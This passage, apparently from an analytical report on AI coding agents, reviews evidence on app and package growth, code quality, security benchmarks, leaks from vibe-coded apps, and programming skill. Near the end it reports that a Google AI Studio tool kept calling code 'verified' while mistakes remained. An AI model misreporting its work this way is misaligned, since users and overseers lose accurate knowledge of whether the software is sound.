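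Searls also argued that one project finished faster than its developer could have managed without AI is enough to prove that AI can help. He had just built one himself in about three hours at a computer, spread over two days, and thought it would have taken weeks by hand. His example counters the claim that AI never speeds up a project, although "weeks" is the kind of estimate Judge had learned to distrust. It doesn't answer Judge's question about why *so many* supposedly productive developers had so little to show for it. Searls admitted that he wouldn't have bothered with the project without AI, so the time he saved is also weak evidence of the result's value.

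Software that nobody publishes, such as the choir treasurer's script or a payroll company's internal tools, won't appear in an app store however long anyone waits. A flat chart is therefore weak evidence against claim 2, that a person without training can get a working program, because many such programs are for private use.

### The surge of 2026

Judge's argument still looked strong in early 2026. Gallagher and Dimmendaal published their version on 12 March, using PyPI, the main public collection of reusable Python code packages. They found no obvious rise in new packages. Among the 15,000 most downloaded packages, the clearest change was that popular ones about AI received 21 to 26 updates in their first year, against about ten for other popular packages. They suspected that heavy investment in AI was paying for much of this extra work.

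In April they added a note that more than 25,000 new packages had appeared on PyPI in March, the month they published, nearly double the number a year earlier. They didn't yet know whether anyone would maintain the packages.

The surge began sooner in Apple's App Store. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) cites estimates that the analytics firm Sensor Tower gave The New York Times. New apps rose by 30% to about 600,000 in 2025, then reached about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, double the number in the same period a year earlier. Some of this growth may have had causes other than AI, since TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* reports that yearly numbers had been recovering for a few years from a low of about 420,000. But the doubling was much faster than that recovery.

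Demirer and colleagues collected their own counts from four marketplaces, and their figure for iOS, the iPhone's operating system, fits Sensor Tower's average of about 93,000 new apps a month in early 2026:

| Marketplace | New programs per month before | New programs per month by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | about 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 |
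| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 |
| SourceForge (mostly desktop software) | no total given | no acceleration |

Demirer and colleagues point out that the modest rise in new Google Play apps reversed a years-long decline from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020. Chrome extensions started to increase in 2024, before agents arrived. Extensions are simpler than phone apps, and autocomplete tools may already have made them easier to write.

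In September, *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about a glut of apps, put the iOS figure at 120,000 a month. But it credits the same researchers, whose own figure for April is closer to 100,000, so the higher figure shouldn't count as evidence of a further rise.

Malo and colleagues, whose data extend later, compared average yearly growth in new packages before and after February 2025. On crates.io, the collection for the Rust language, growth jumped from 19% to 123%. On PyPI it rose from 1% to 23%, only back to about its rate before ChatGPT. However, an average over the whole period can hide a late jump like the one in March. The Ruby and PHP collections also grew faster. To exclude throwaway uploads, the researchers also counted only PyPI projects that had another release within 90 days, and growth in these picked up too.

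GitHub activity also rose. Developers sent code to public projects 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a usual yearly increase of about 15%. The number of new public repositories, which normally hold one project each, was 67% higher over twelve months than over the previous twelve. In September 2026, Malo and colleagues counted 16.5 million public commits that credited an AI tool, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. Part of that increase may come from tools adding the credit more often.

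Hobby projects followed the pattern too. Show HN is a section of the programmers' forum Hacker News where people present things they have built. In *The shovelware cometh*, Santo (2026) writes that he found Judge's question compelling in 2025 but changed his expectations when Show HN posts more than doubled in a year. When anythingworks posted a similar count in *Show HN submissions have tripled since 2023*, a reader objected that people might be sharing a larger proportion of their projects, since Judge's charts showed no rise in new GitHub repositories. The objection was sensible at the time, but it became much weaker once repositories rose too.

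None of these counts proves that agents caused the surge. Malo and colleagues note that spam and changes in the registries' rules and in the population of developers could also have contributed. They still find faster growth when they move the turning point in their statistical model by several months, but the best-fitting date differs between registries. Still, the increase appears in so many places so soon after agents improved that agents are probably a large part of the explanation.

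### Which claims the surge supports

The surge is strong evidence for claim 1, that writing code now takes little effort. It also refutes the idea that people aren't releasing more software than before. It doesn't confirm that developers are ten times as productive, because the number of apps would double whether existing developers published twice as many or an equal number of newcomers published at the same rate.

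The surge also supports claim 2 if newcomers account for much of it. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. That suggests many newcomers, but the total includes inactive accounts, and opening an account takes no skill. Stephen Robles got a coffee-shop finder into the App Store without being able to code, but we can't tell from the store's totals how many other app authors couldn't code.

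Counts of new programs provide almost no evidence for or against claim 3, that untrained people can build software others depend on and keep it running. One of the fastest projects that Malo and colleagues describe is the Craft suite, an attempt to re-create Photoshop, Word, AutoCAD and nine other commercial programs. Its developers started all twelve between 30 September and 7 October 2026, and after twelve days of public work, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code. At least 61% of the commits credited an AI. But by the project's own plans, the median program was only 50% ready for real work, and hundreds of outside contributors had offered changes. A count of new repositories would include all twelve programs, whether or not anyone can use them yet.

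The surge doesn't settle claim 4 either, because a count of apps doesn't show what programmers earn or whether professionals make better ones.

### More apps, but little more use

*App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the number of new apps doubled while App Store downloads, counting old and new apps together, rose by only 2%. Demirer and colleagues measured the use of new software alone, adding up the use that each month's releases attracted in their first three months. They had usage data for three of the four marketplaces. For new software, total ratings on iOS and total downloads on Google Play stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025, while downloads of Chrome extensions continued to fall.

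A larger share of the new programs also went almost unnoticed. The share of iOS apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps also didn't help users by better matching particular tastes.

That goes too far, because the number of successful apps can grow even when a larger share fails. If new iOS apps rose from 45,000 to 90,000 a month while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from about 9,500 to 12,600. Some of those apps could suit their users better than what those users had before. The data do rule out a large increase in total use, at least for the first three months.

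**Poor quality** is the most common explanation in the press. Mehrotra (2026), in *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store*, describes users as tired of sorting through low-effort apps. But hardly anybody has judged an app with three ratings, so low use alone can't prove that it is bad. A more convincing version is that people used to drop weak ideas because building them cost too much. Before paying a developer for months, they would ask whether anybody wanted another habit tracker. Someone who can now build one in a weekend may publish it to find out.

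**Slow discovery** would have the same effect even if the new apps were as good as the old ones. Search results and recommendations can show only a limited number of apps. In *Is Show HN Dead?*, Cnops (2026) noticed that his project quickly disappeared from Show HN's first page among the other posts. Good software can also take years to catch on. Bruno, a free alternative to the programmers' tool Postman, existed before ChatGPT. By 2026, it had 54% as many yearly installs as Postman through Homebrew, a service for installing software. A count covering only the three months after Bruno's launch would have missed nearly all of its installs.

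People who now argue that the new apps haven't attracted users are therefore repeating Judge's argument, but about users instead of apps. Their argument has the same weakness, because the usage data cover barely a year of apps made with agents. Counting how many people still use 2025's apps in 2027 would be a better test. It would also help show whether apps lack users because people are slow to find them or because the apps are poor, which Demirer and colleagues say their data can't show.

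**Saturated demand** is a third possibility, since people have limited time to spend on their phones. The 2% rise in downloads fits this, but the growth in spending doesn't. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing that worldwide spending on non-game apps rose 14.6% in a year, to $24.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Generative AI apps drove much of that growth. Huxiu reports that US revenue from productivity apps roughly doubled, mainly because of general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. So people do take up new software when it lets them do something they couldn't do before. They may have little use for more small, single-purpose apps, especially if an assistant they already pay for can do the same job.

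**Tools built for one user** mean that app stores undercount both new software and its use. They don't explain why an app in a store goes unused, unless its author published it mainly for personal use. In McKinsey's May and June 2026 survey of organizations, which Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said they had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed with coding agents. The survey had 1,719 responses from 97 countries, but it didn't measure how much money respondents saved or whether their tools worked.

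In the US national accounts, by contrast, the software that companies build for themselves fell from 14.0% of software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software gained share. But the accounts value in-house software by what companies pay their developers. If the payroll company's programmer builds three internal tools this year instead of one, on the same salary, the official value of that work stays the same.

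## Where generated code is adequate and where it is unreliable

Counts of apps and downloads don't show whether the software is good enough for its users. Code is adequate if it is fit for a stated use, so the same program can be adequate for one person and inadequate for another. The choir treasurer's script is adequate if it marks the right members as paid, even if it is badly written. It probably wouldn't be adequate for two hundred choirs with different banks.

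### Fitness for a stated use

People often judge code by whether it runs or passes its tests, which is easier to observe than whether it is fit for its purpose. A program runs if it starts and does something, even if it does the wrong thing. The clinic's booking page ran while giving two patients the same appointment. Tests cover only the cases somebody wrote them for, and the clinic's tests left out flu vaccinations.

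Code is well written if the next programmer can easily change it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) quotes the international standard ISO 25010, which calls this quality maintainability and defines it by how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product. Maintainability is separate from correctness, so an ugly script can calculate holiday pay correctly where more readable code applies the wrong rule.

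Someone who only uses a program can't see how well written it is. In *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, da Mota (2026) gave Lovable, v0 and Replit the same request for a wildlife-park app, three times each. The nine results ranged from about 5,600 to 16,800 lines. Around 60% of the lines in Replit's versions were duplicates, compared with at most 7% in v0's. The duplicates would make later changes harder. The study had no human-written version of the app, so it can't show whether programmers would have done better.

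Whether code is fit for its use depends partly on how likely a fault is to go unnoticed. The treasurer can check the spreadsheet in a few minutes, but checking a payslip means redoing the calculation. Nobody else can check a rule that only the nurse knows, so it matters whether the requirements are written down. Old codebases are riskier than new ones because they contain unexplained rules that other parts of the code depend on.

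A program whose failure would do serious harm needs much stronger evidence that it is adequate, as the threshold calculation for the payroll showed. Attackers make a fault more likely to cause harm, and make that harm worse, because they search for inputs that an ordinary patient would never type. A page that must last ten years also has to keep working through many changes, unlike a script needed for only one weekend.

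### Following lines of code after the merge

Most tests of agents end when the code passes, but Xia and Miller followed code for up to thirteen months after it was merged. They began with 2,860 public GitHub projects and kept 182 that were active, had used agents for at least three months and were small enough to analyze. For every line that a person or an agent added between May 2025 and May 2026, they recorded whether a later commit changed or deleted it, and what that commit was for.

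Suppose line 40 of the booking page gives returning patients ten minutes. Somebody adds three lines above it, so the tracking program looks for it at line 43. When a later commit changes ten minutes to fifteen, the program counts the original line as ended and classifies that commit as a bug fix, a new feature or another kind of work. Xia and Miller checked the results with git blame, a command that lists which commit last changed each line of a file. Their statistics also account for a line merged in April 2026 having had less time to change than one merged the previous June.

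Overall, agents' code changed about as often as people's. The estimated rate was 11% higher, with an interval from 15% lower to 45% higher. But agents' lines had a 46% higher rate of bug fixes, with an interval from 2% to 108% higher. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed about 40 of every thousand lines written by agents, compared with 27 of every thousand written by people. People made more than half of the fixes to agents' code.

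Having thirteen more lines in every thousand later changed by a bug fix may be acceptable for a booking page that the clinic couldn't otherwise afford. But a rate per line doesn't account for the amount of code. If an agent writes 3,000 lines where a programmer would have written 1,000, bug fixes later change 120 lines instead of 27.

Xia and Miller also ran two security scanners on every commit, one for risky patterns in the code and one for outside libraries with known vulnerabilities. For the same amount of changed code, agents' commits introduced 14% more warnings about risky patterns, including 51% more of the most serious ones, and 10% more warnings about vulnerable libraries. Some scanner warnings are false alarms.

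The amount of later work varied enormously between projects. Of six characteristics that might explain this, only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically clear link. Each extra 10 percentage points in that share was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' lines relative to people's lines. A project that merges 60% of its pull requests unreviewed would have about 32% more of this relative maintenance than one that merges 10%. The maintenance measure covers every kind of later change, including new features. The six characteristics together accounted for only 6% of the variation.

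These associations don't prove that agents or missing reviews caused the extra work. Xia and Miller compared lines within the same project and controlled for file type, but nobody assigned the tasks at random. A team might give agents the new features, which would need more fixes whoever wrote them. It might also keep the delicate work for its programmers, which would make the agents look better than they are. And a team that skips review may be skipping other precautions.

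### How firm is the excess of bug fixes?

In November, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied Xia and Miller's design to another collection of 215 projects, as closely as their data allowed. They also found no clear difference in how often agents' and people's code changed. The result for corrective maintenance depended on how they sorted the later commits. When they applied keyword rules first, agents' code needed 32% less corrective maintenance than people's, and when they used language models to sort the commits, it needed 37% more, though chance could explain either figure.

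Keyword rules make crude mistakes. They counted one commit that restyled code as a repair because its description began with "fix:". On 618 hand-labeled commits, language models agreed with the human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and the keyword rules did much worse. Xia and Miller sorted more carefully than these rules do, and used a language model for unclear cases. Rahman and colleagues also studied older code, merged before August 2025. Their result therefore doesn't refute the 46%, but an estimate whose interval starts at 2% needs other evidence to support it.

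*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) counts merged pull requests that somebody later had to repair. It finds a verified fix after 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of people's in the same projects over the same period. If agents' pull requests were larger, that could explain part of the gap. In both groups, more than 96% of merges had no verified fix.

Agents' code sometimes lasts longer than people's. In Rahman and colleagues' data, lines written by GitHub's Copilot were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects. That is encouraging, but code also stays unchanged when nobody uses it or people are afraid to change it. People made 88% of the later commits that changed agents' code, so projects that adopted agents still needed someone who could maintain that code.

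A team's own record may matter more to it than the average. In one project, later commits changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of the lines written by people. In another, later commits changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human lines, though the agents had written only 30 lines. A company can make the same comparison if it labels its generated code.

### Speed that faded and complexity that stayed

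Even if each line works, the codebase as a whole can become harder to work on. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a difference-in-differences design to compare 806 GitHub projects that adopted the Cursor editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months.

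The effects on quality lasted longer. Automatic warnings about likely problems stayed about 30% higher, and code complexity, a score that estimates how hard code is for a person to follow, stayed about 42% higher. Much of the increase came from having more code. Once the researchers allowed for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and added about 9% to complexity.

He et al. estimate that complex code slows later work, but complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the whole gain in speed, which they think unlikely. They find it plausible that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped. Projects still showed a gain in speed in periods when developers were updating their Cursor settings. The two-month figure is therefore an average across adopters, including those who gave up, not a limit on what the tool could do.

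Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, repeated the analysis in January with newer agents, which most of the projects had adopted around mid-2025. In 401 projects with no earlier sign of an AI editor, commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%. In 117 projects that had used one before, neither rose clearly. The researchers suggest that these teams had already gained most of the benefit, but their projects were also more popular and busier, which may have made it harder to merge changes quickly.

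Complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%. But in the projects with an earlier AI editor, it was already elevated two months before the first pull request from an agent, so agents can't have caused all of the rise. He et al. also point out that complexity scores were designed for human-written code. If agents do most of the code reading in the future, a high score may matter less than it used to.

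Borg and colleagues ran an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professionals, to test whether AI-assisted code is harder to change. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then each received one of the results at random and extended it without AI. They took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the original developer had used AI. The lead author works for CodeScene, a company that sells code analysis, but the completion times don't depend on its product.

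This is the strongest support for the reply that critics hold generated code to a standard that human code also fails to meet. But it applies to the assistants of late 2024, used by professionals on one fairly small application. The experiment did not include code that an agent wrote and nobody read.

There is less evidence about old codebases and long-term maintenance. Michels and colleagues conjecture that the gains from AI are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature codebases, but they found no study designed to test this. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan for research on how AI-generated code ages, describes the long-term maintainability of that code as insufficiently understood. Coding agents spread in 2025, so nobody can yet examine a booking system that they have maintained for ten years.

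### Code that attackers can reach

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is one of the newest security tests. Wu, Ge and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each at three sizes: a function, a whole file, or a larger part of the project. An agent then wrote the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

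Depending on the agent, the code worked on 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and resisted the attack, at only 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked on 89% of tasks but both worked and resisted the attack on only 24.7%, so nearly three-quarters of its working solutions were vulnerable.

One task was to import data from an uploaded archive. The agent Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines, used its own tests to find and fix a fault, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the import worked. It failed all four security tests because it used a standard reading routine in which the uploaded file determines what kinds of objects the program creates. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same routine. A receptionist trying the import with ordinary files couldn't have told the safe version from the unsafe one.

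The benchmark shows that working code from the best agents tested can't be assumed to be secure. It doesn't show that three-quarters of generated software is insecure, because Wu and colleagues built every task around a vulnerability that had already occurred in real software, and they favored difficult cases. The original programmers had, in effect, failed every task, but no new group of programmers attempted them, so the benchmark can't be used to rank people against agents.

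The agents did best when security required only careful coding, such as checking that a program doesn't read past the end of a list. Across all six agents, 34% of attempts at tasks involving such memory faults produced code that worked and was secure. The figure was below 1% when the program had to withhold information that the description hadn't called private. On the clinic's page, code with this fault might send every patient's phone number to the browser but display only the names.

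When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from about 25% to 46%, and two of the other three agents they tried gained around 16 points. The agents' code worked about as often as before, but they still rarely withheld the information they should have. A precise rule, such as "patients may see only their own appointments", might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

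Using a second model could also help. Between them, the six agents solved 44% of the tasks securely, while the best one alone solved 25%, so one agent may catch a fault that another would leave in. None solved the other 56% securely. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen model helped write the tests and was one of the six agents, but Qwen ranked in the middle.

### Apps that went online without a review

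In March 2025 a founder with no technical background advertised that Enrichlead, a paid online service built with Cursor, contained "zero hand written code". Michels and colleagues report that within 48 hours people were exploiting access keys left in the code that every visitor's browser downloads, and getting around the payment page, and that the founder soon shut the service down.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a much larger leak in February 2026. Its creator had also announced that he hadn't written a line of the code. The security firm Wiz found that the database didn't restrict which records each user could read, exposing about 4.75 million records and 1.5 million access tokens. Both services had worked well enough to attract users, and a web developer who reviewed them before launch would probably have checked for these faults.

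Two large scans give a rough idea of how common such leaks are. According to Michels and colleagues, the security firm RedAccess found sensitive company data in about 5,000 of 380,000 public items built with Lovable, Replit and two similar services, or 1.3%. In a personal blog post, *Lovable AI Data Leak*, Ganglani (2026) reports that researchers found private data leaking from about 4,000 of 159,041 Lovable apps, or 2.5%. The risk is probably higher for apps that store private data, because many of the other apps scanned have nothing to leak. Neither figure comes with a comparison to websites built by programmers, which also leak data.

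Da Mota notes that a vulnerability recorded in 2025 had already exposed user data in more than 170 apps made with Lovable.

### Figures from companies that sell the remedy

Some of the most quoted numbers on the quality of generated code come from vendors. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.8 issues in those with an AI co-author and 6.5 in the others. Veracode, which sells security testing, reported in October 2025 that AI-generated code was becoming more correct but not more secure. GitClear, which sells measurements of programmers' work, found that code duplication rose roughly fourfold between 2021 and 2024.

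All three companies benefit when customers worry about their code. GitClear's figures also describe changes in programming as a whole, so they can't separate AI from other causes. Michels and colleagues find it informative that the vendors' results agree in direction, but companies with the same interest may share the same bias. Xia and Miller, who had no such product to sell, also found more security warnings in agents' code, though mostly by smaller margins than CodeRabbit's.

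### What better models could change

Most of these measurements describe agents that companies have since replaced. The data from He and colleagues end in August 2025, and even Wu and colleagues tested neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra. Today's agents may well need fewer bug fixes, and some evidence suggests that security can improve. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had more often planned and tested for the relevant weakness when its working code was secure than when it was insecure. Companies can train agents to do both more consistently.

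Better training won't supply rules that nobody has stated, such as who may see patients' phone numbers. A company can reduce the risk that generated code breaks such rules by writing them down and testing the code against them.

Amazon took a stricter precaution in March 2026, after two serious failures of its online store. For 90 days, changes to about 335 critical systems needed review by two people and formal approval. An internal document had mentioned AI-assisted changes in connection with a recent series of incidents, but the company publicly blamed badly configured access controls. Two-person review makes sense under either explanation because it can catch faults in code written by people or AI.

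### Six kinds of software

The judgments in this table are based on the evidence above and on how serious a failure would be. A program can move to a stricter row without any change to its code. The treasurer's script becomes an internal tool as soon as the whole committee relies on it, and the clinic's prototype becomes a public site when the first real patient uses it to book.

| Software | What the evidence supports | What checking it needs |
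|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script for its author | Adequate without reading the code, if the author would recognize a wrong answer | Compare the output with a trusted source and keep a copy of the original data |
| Prototype with invented data | Adequate for trying out an idea, but a working demonstration is no evidence of security | Let the intended users try it, and keep real customers' data out |
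| Internal tool for one team | Can work for months, as Heshie Brody's insurance tool did, but its owner may be unable to change it | Test the important cases after every change, limit who can reach it, and name someone who can repair it |
| Public site that stores personal data | Likely to work, but not to be presumed secure: even the best agent Wu and colleagues tested left most of their known weaknesses open | Write down who may see what, have a trained person review the security, and try attacks before launch and after changes |
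| Change to an old codebase that people depend on | Usable with review. Xia and Miller found more bug fixes in agents' code, which Rahman and colleagues could not confirm | Run the existing tests, get a review from someone who knows the system, and be ready to undo the change |
| Payroll, payment or medical system | No support for using it unchecked, because these studies of open-source projects and test tasks didn't measure harm to patients or employees | Test against independently calculated results, run it beside the old system, require a second reviewer, and obtain any approval the law demands |

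## Whether building software still takes skill

A generated booking page may be good enough for the clinic even if the receptionist couldn't have produced it. It may have taken a programmer who knew what to ask for and what to test. If almost anyone could do the job after an afternoon's practice, building software would have become what economists call low-skill work.

### What low-skill work means

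Economists usually call work low-skill if a newcomer can do it properly after little schooling and brief training. Cleaning hotel rooms, for example, is tiring, and guests notice bad work, but a hotel can train a replacement in days, so ten years' experience adds little to a cleaner's pay. The extra pay that training or experience brings is called the skill premium.

Work can become easier without becoming low-skill. Word processors made contracts much easier to type, but a lawyer still has to know what belongs in one. Four tests help to tell whether AI has changed software more deeply than that:

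1. Do novices with AI do as well as experts with AI?
2. Does AI narrow the gap between them?
3. Has the skill premium fallen?
4. Can people do the work without the knowledge that training gives?

AI can narrow the gap between novices and experts without closing it. Suppose that, out of 100 points, a novice scores 40 without AI and 70 with it, while an expert goes from 80 to 90. The gap has halved, but the expert still does better. The skill premium, the extra pay that trained programmers earn, could also fall for a reason unrelated to AI, such as too many people training as programmers. The strongest claim about easy software, that trained programmers get neither better results nor higher pay than anyone else, requires both the gap and the premium to disappear.

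### Novices and experts with the same agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computing students to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students who had scored higher on a web programming quiz built better games with the chatbot, but quiz scores made no clear difference among students with the agent.

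That is a pass on the first test, but the task was easy. Nearly everyone with the agent scored highly, so the task can't separate novices from experts. The participants had also been coding for more than five years on average, so even the weaker ones had far more experience than the clinic's receptionist.

Skill did predict results on a harder set of tasks. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students in Zurich build or extend small web applications by writing prompts, without ever seeing the code. A grader who didn't know whose work it was scored each feature, and the average score was only 0.45 out of 1. Students who knew more computer science tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.39. If the scores follow a bell curve, the student who knows more computer science in a randomly chosen pair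 would build the better application about 63% of the time. For writing skill, the correlation was 0.29, which gives about 59%.

These advantages are real but modest. Computing knowledge and writing skill together accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in results. All the students had taken an introductory computing course, so the advantage over complete beginners might be larger. The link between computing knowledge and results weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers allowed for general reasoning ability. Practice with chatbots can't explain the link either, since students who used language models more often did slightly worse. The study can't prove that computing courses cause better vibe coding, because nobody assigned the students to take them.

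Figures from everyday use look more favorable to novices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. But people chose their own tasks, which may differ in difficulty. An accountant who automates a spreadsheet and an engineer who repairs a payment system each count as one success. Anthropic also counted a session as successful if the person achieved their aim with some evidence for it, such as passing tests, so the success rates don't show whether the program still worked a month later.

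In the same data, sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject of the work. If the accountant succeeds because they know accounting, the work still takes skill, though not skill in programming.

### Who gains more from AI

Cui and colleagues gave an autocomplete tool to randomly chosen company developers and found larger gains among those who had joined their company recently. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) instead found larger gains among more experienced developers. They trained a program to recognize AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers in six countries. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers.

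The researchers compared each American developer's commits in different quarters. A developer who went from using no AI to the national average of 29% made about 3.6% more commits. Senior developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%, accounted for the whole gain, while the effect for early-career developers was not statistically significant. In Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, Daniotti makes a stronger claim: "Beginners hardly benefit at all." But a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The study also counted commits to open-source Python projects and didn't measure the quality of the work.

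The two studies also define junior developers differently. One uses tenure at the company, which can be short even for someone who has programmed for fifteen years, while Daniotti and colleagues counted years of activity on GitHub. A junior employee whose manager assigns tasks also has less choice than a volunteer about how to use the time saved.

*Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) offers an explanation based on that choice. Ye studied open-source projects owned by US public companies before and after Copilot's launch in June 2022. Among developers who used languages that AI handled well, seniors' coding activity rose by about 9% more than juniors'. But projects led by these juniors were more novel than those led by seniors. Ye suggests that when AI lets anybody produce competent code, employers can no longer learn much about developers from it, so juniors, who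 still have to prove themselves, put more effort into original projects. If so, counting commits understates what juniors gained.

AI can raise juniors' output by a larger percentage than seniors' and still leave juniors further behind. Suppose a junior finishes 10 tasks a month and a senior finishes 20. If AI raises the junior's output by 30% and the senior's by 20%, the junior finishes 13 tasks and the senior 24. The senior now finishes about 1.8 times as many tasks as the junior, down from 2 times, but the difference has grown from 10 tasks to 11.

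All these results are for autocomplete tools and chatbots, and agents could change who benefits most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) cites an economic model by Ide and Talamàs in which AI that assists people helps the least knowledgeable most, while AI that works on its own helps the most knowledgeable. That prediction is about workers in general, and it may not hold for programmers, since the results for the older tools conflict.

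### Jobs, pay and enrollment

If building software had become low-skill work, employers should be replacing experienced programmers with cheaper people with little training. After companies adopted agents, Chen and Stratton found no clear change in employment at the 718 companies whose output they studied. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in engineering jobs.

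The second figure is imprecise enough to be consistent with a company of 100 engineers losing 13 jobs to agents. The comparison with companies that hadn't yet adopted agents would also miss a fall in hiring that affected both groups. And a company that replaced ten juniors with ten seniors would show no change, even though its demand for experience had risen.

Some evidence points to that kind of shift. Ye cites two 2025 studies, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen and by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, which found that entry-level hiring had declined in work that AI tends to automate, while senior positions were unaffected. Both cover many occupations besides programming. The drop in entry-level hiring is nearly the opposite of what deskilling predicts, and it suggests that AI is taking over the tasks companies used to give to people who were still learning.

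A project at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco illustrates how this could happen. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer with more than eight years' experience who directed four AI agents in building a platform for digital signatures. The bank had planned six three-week periods of work for a team of four. The engineer finished in three periods, using an eighth of the planned staff time, and the bank found one fault in final checks and none after release. Such an engineer becomes more valuable to the bank, while the other three places on the team disappear, so the skill premium and the number of unemployed programmers could rise together.

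Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that the agents multiplied the engineer's expertise and didn't replace it. Their account fits that conclusion, but nobody gave a newcomer the same job and agents, so the case can't show how much of the engineer's experience was necessary. Three of the five authors work for the bank.

AI may also be changing which skills employers reward. Ye matched developers to their employment records and found that juniors with more exposure to AI were 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given quarter. Among those who moved, the more innovative developers tended to get promotions, while those who had mainly written code tended to move down. The data come from the early years of Copilot, but they suggest that employers can start to reward innovation more than before and routine coding less.

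Average pay is a poor guide to the skill premium because it depends on who still has a job. Suppose a company pays ten juniors $100,000 each and ten seniors $150,000 each, an average of $125,000. If it lets five juniors go, the average rises to about $133,000 even though nobody got a raise. It would be more useful to track the pay of experienced and inexperienced people who do the same work with the same tools.

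Students have reacted more visibly than employers. Undergraduate enrollment in US computing programs has fallen after years of growth, and journalists blame AI and the loss of entry-level jobs. But enrollment reflects what students expect to happen to jobs, and they could be wrong. If enrollment stays low and companies still need trained programmers in 2030, the shortage would raise the premium on their skills.

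### Which knowledge an agent can supply

Programmers have traditionally needed to know the language they work in. Someone who writes Python every day may take months to become productive in Rust. Quispe and Xu tested whether agents remove this barrier by following 5,346 GitHub developers around the time they first used Claude Code. In the month of first use, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5 from an average of 0.9. The number of languages they had never used before rose by 1.2, about four times the usual rate.

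Agents may not have caused all of this increase, because a developer may decide to write something in Rust first and then install an agent to help. Quispe and Xu say they can't rule this out. To check whether they were just counting the agent's own output, they left out every commit that credited Claude, and about two-thirds of the increase in languages remained. Both have worked at GitHub, which sells coding agents.

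Quispe and Xu say the result expands what developers can produce, but not what they know. The Python programmer can deliver a Rust program by directing an agent and checking its work, without learning to write Rust unaided. In their model, they assume that the agent's work is worth nothing to someone who can't specify and verify it. They can't test this assumption on people who have never programmed, because everyone in their data was already a developer.

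A few studies from 2026 do follow such people. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with no programming background who wanted an app for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, had Google's tool build the app, then tested it and got the bugs corrected, all in Romanian. She had far less training than a programmer, but she had prepared by taking an online course in Google's AI tools and making more than 20 smaller projects.

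In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), a non-developer did about 80% of the work on a more complicated app and a developer did the rest, with repeated rounds of testing and correction. The tool kept describing the code as verified while it still contained mistakes, some of them in the basic design. The paper takes the finished app as proof that even non-developers can get a bug-free program. The app can't prove that, because a developer did part of the work and testing can't show that a program has no bugs left.

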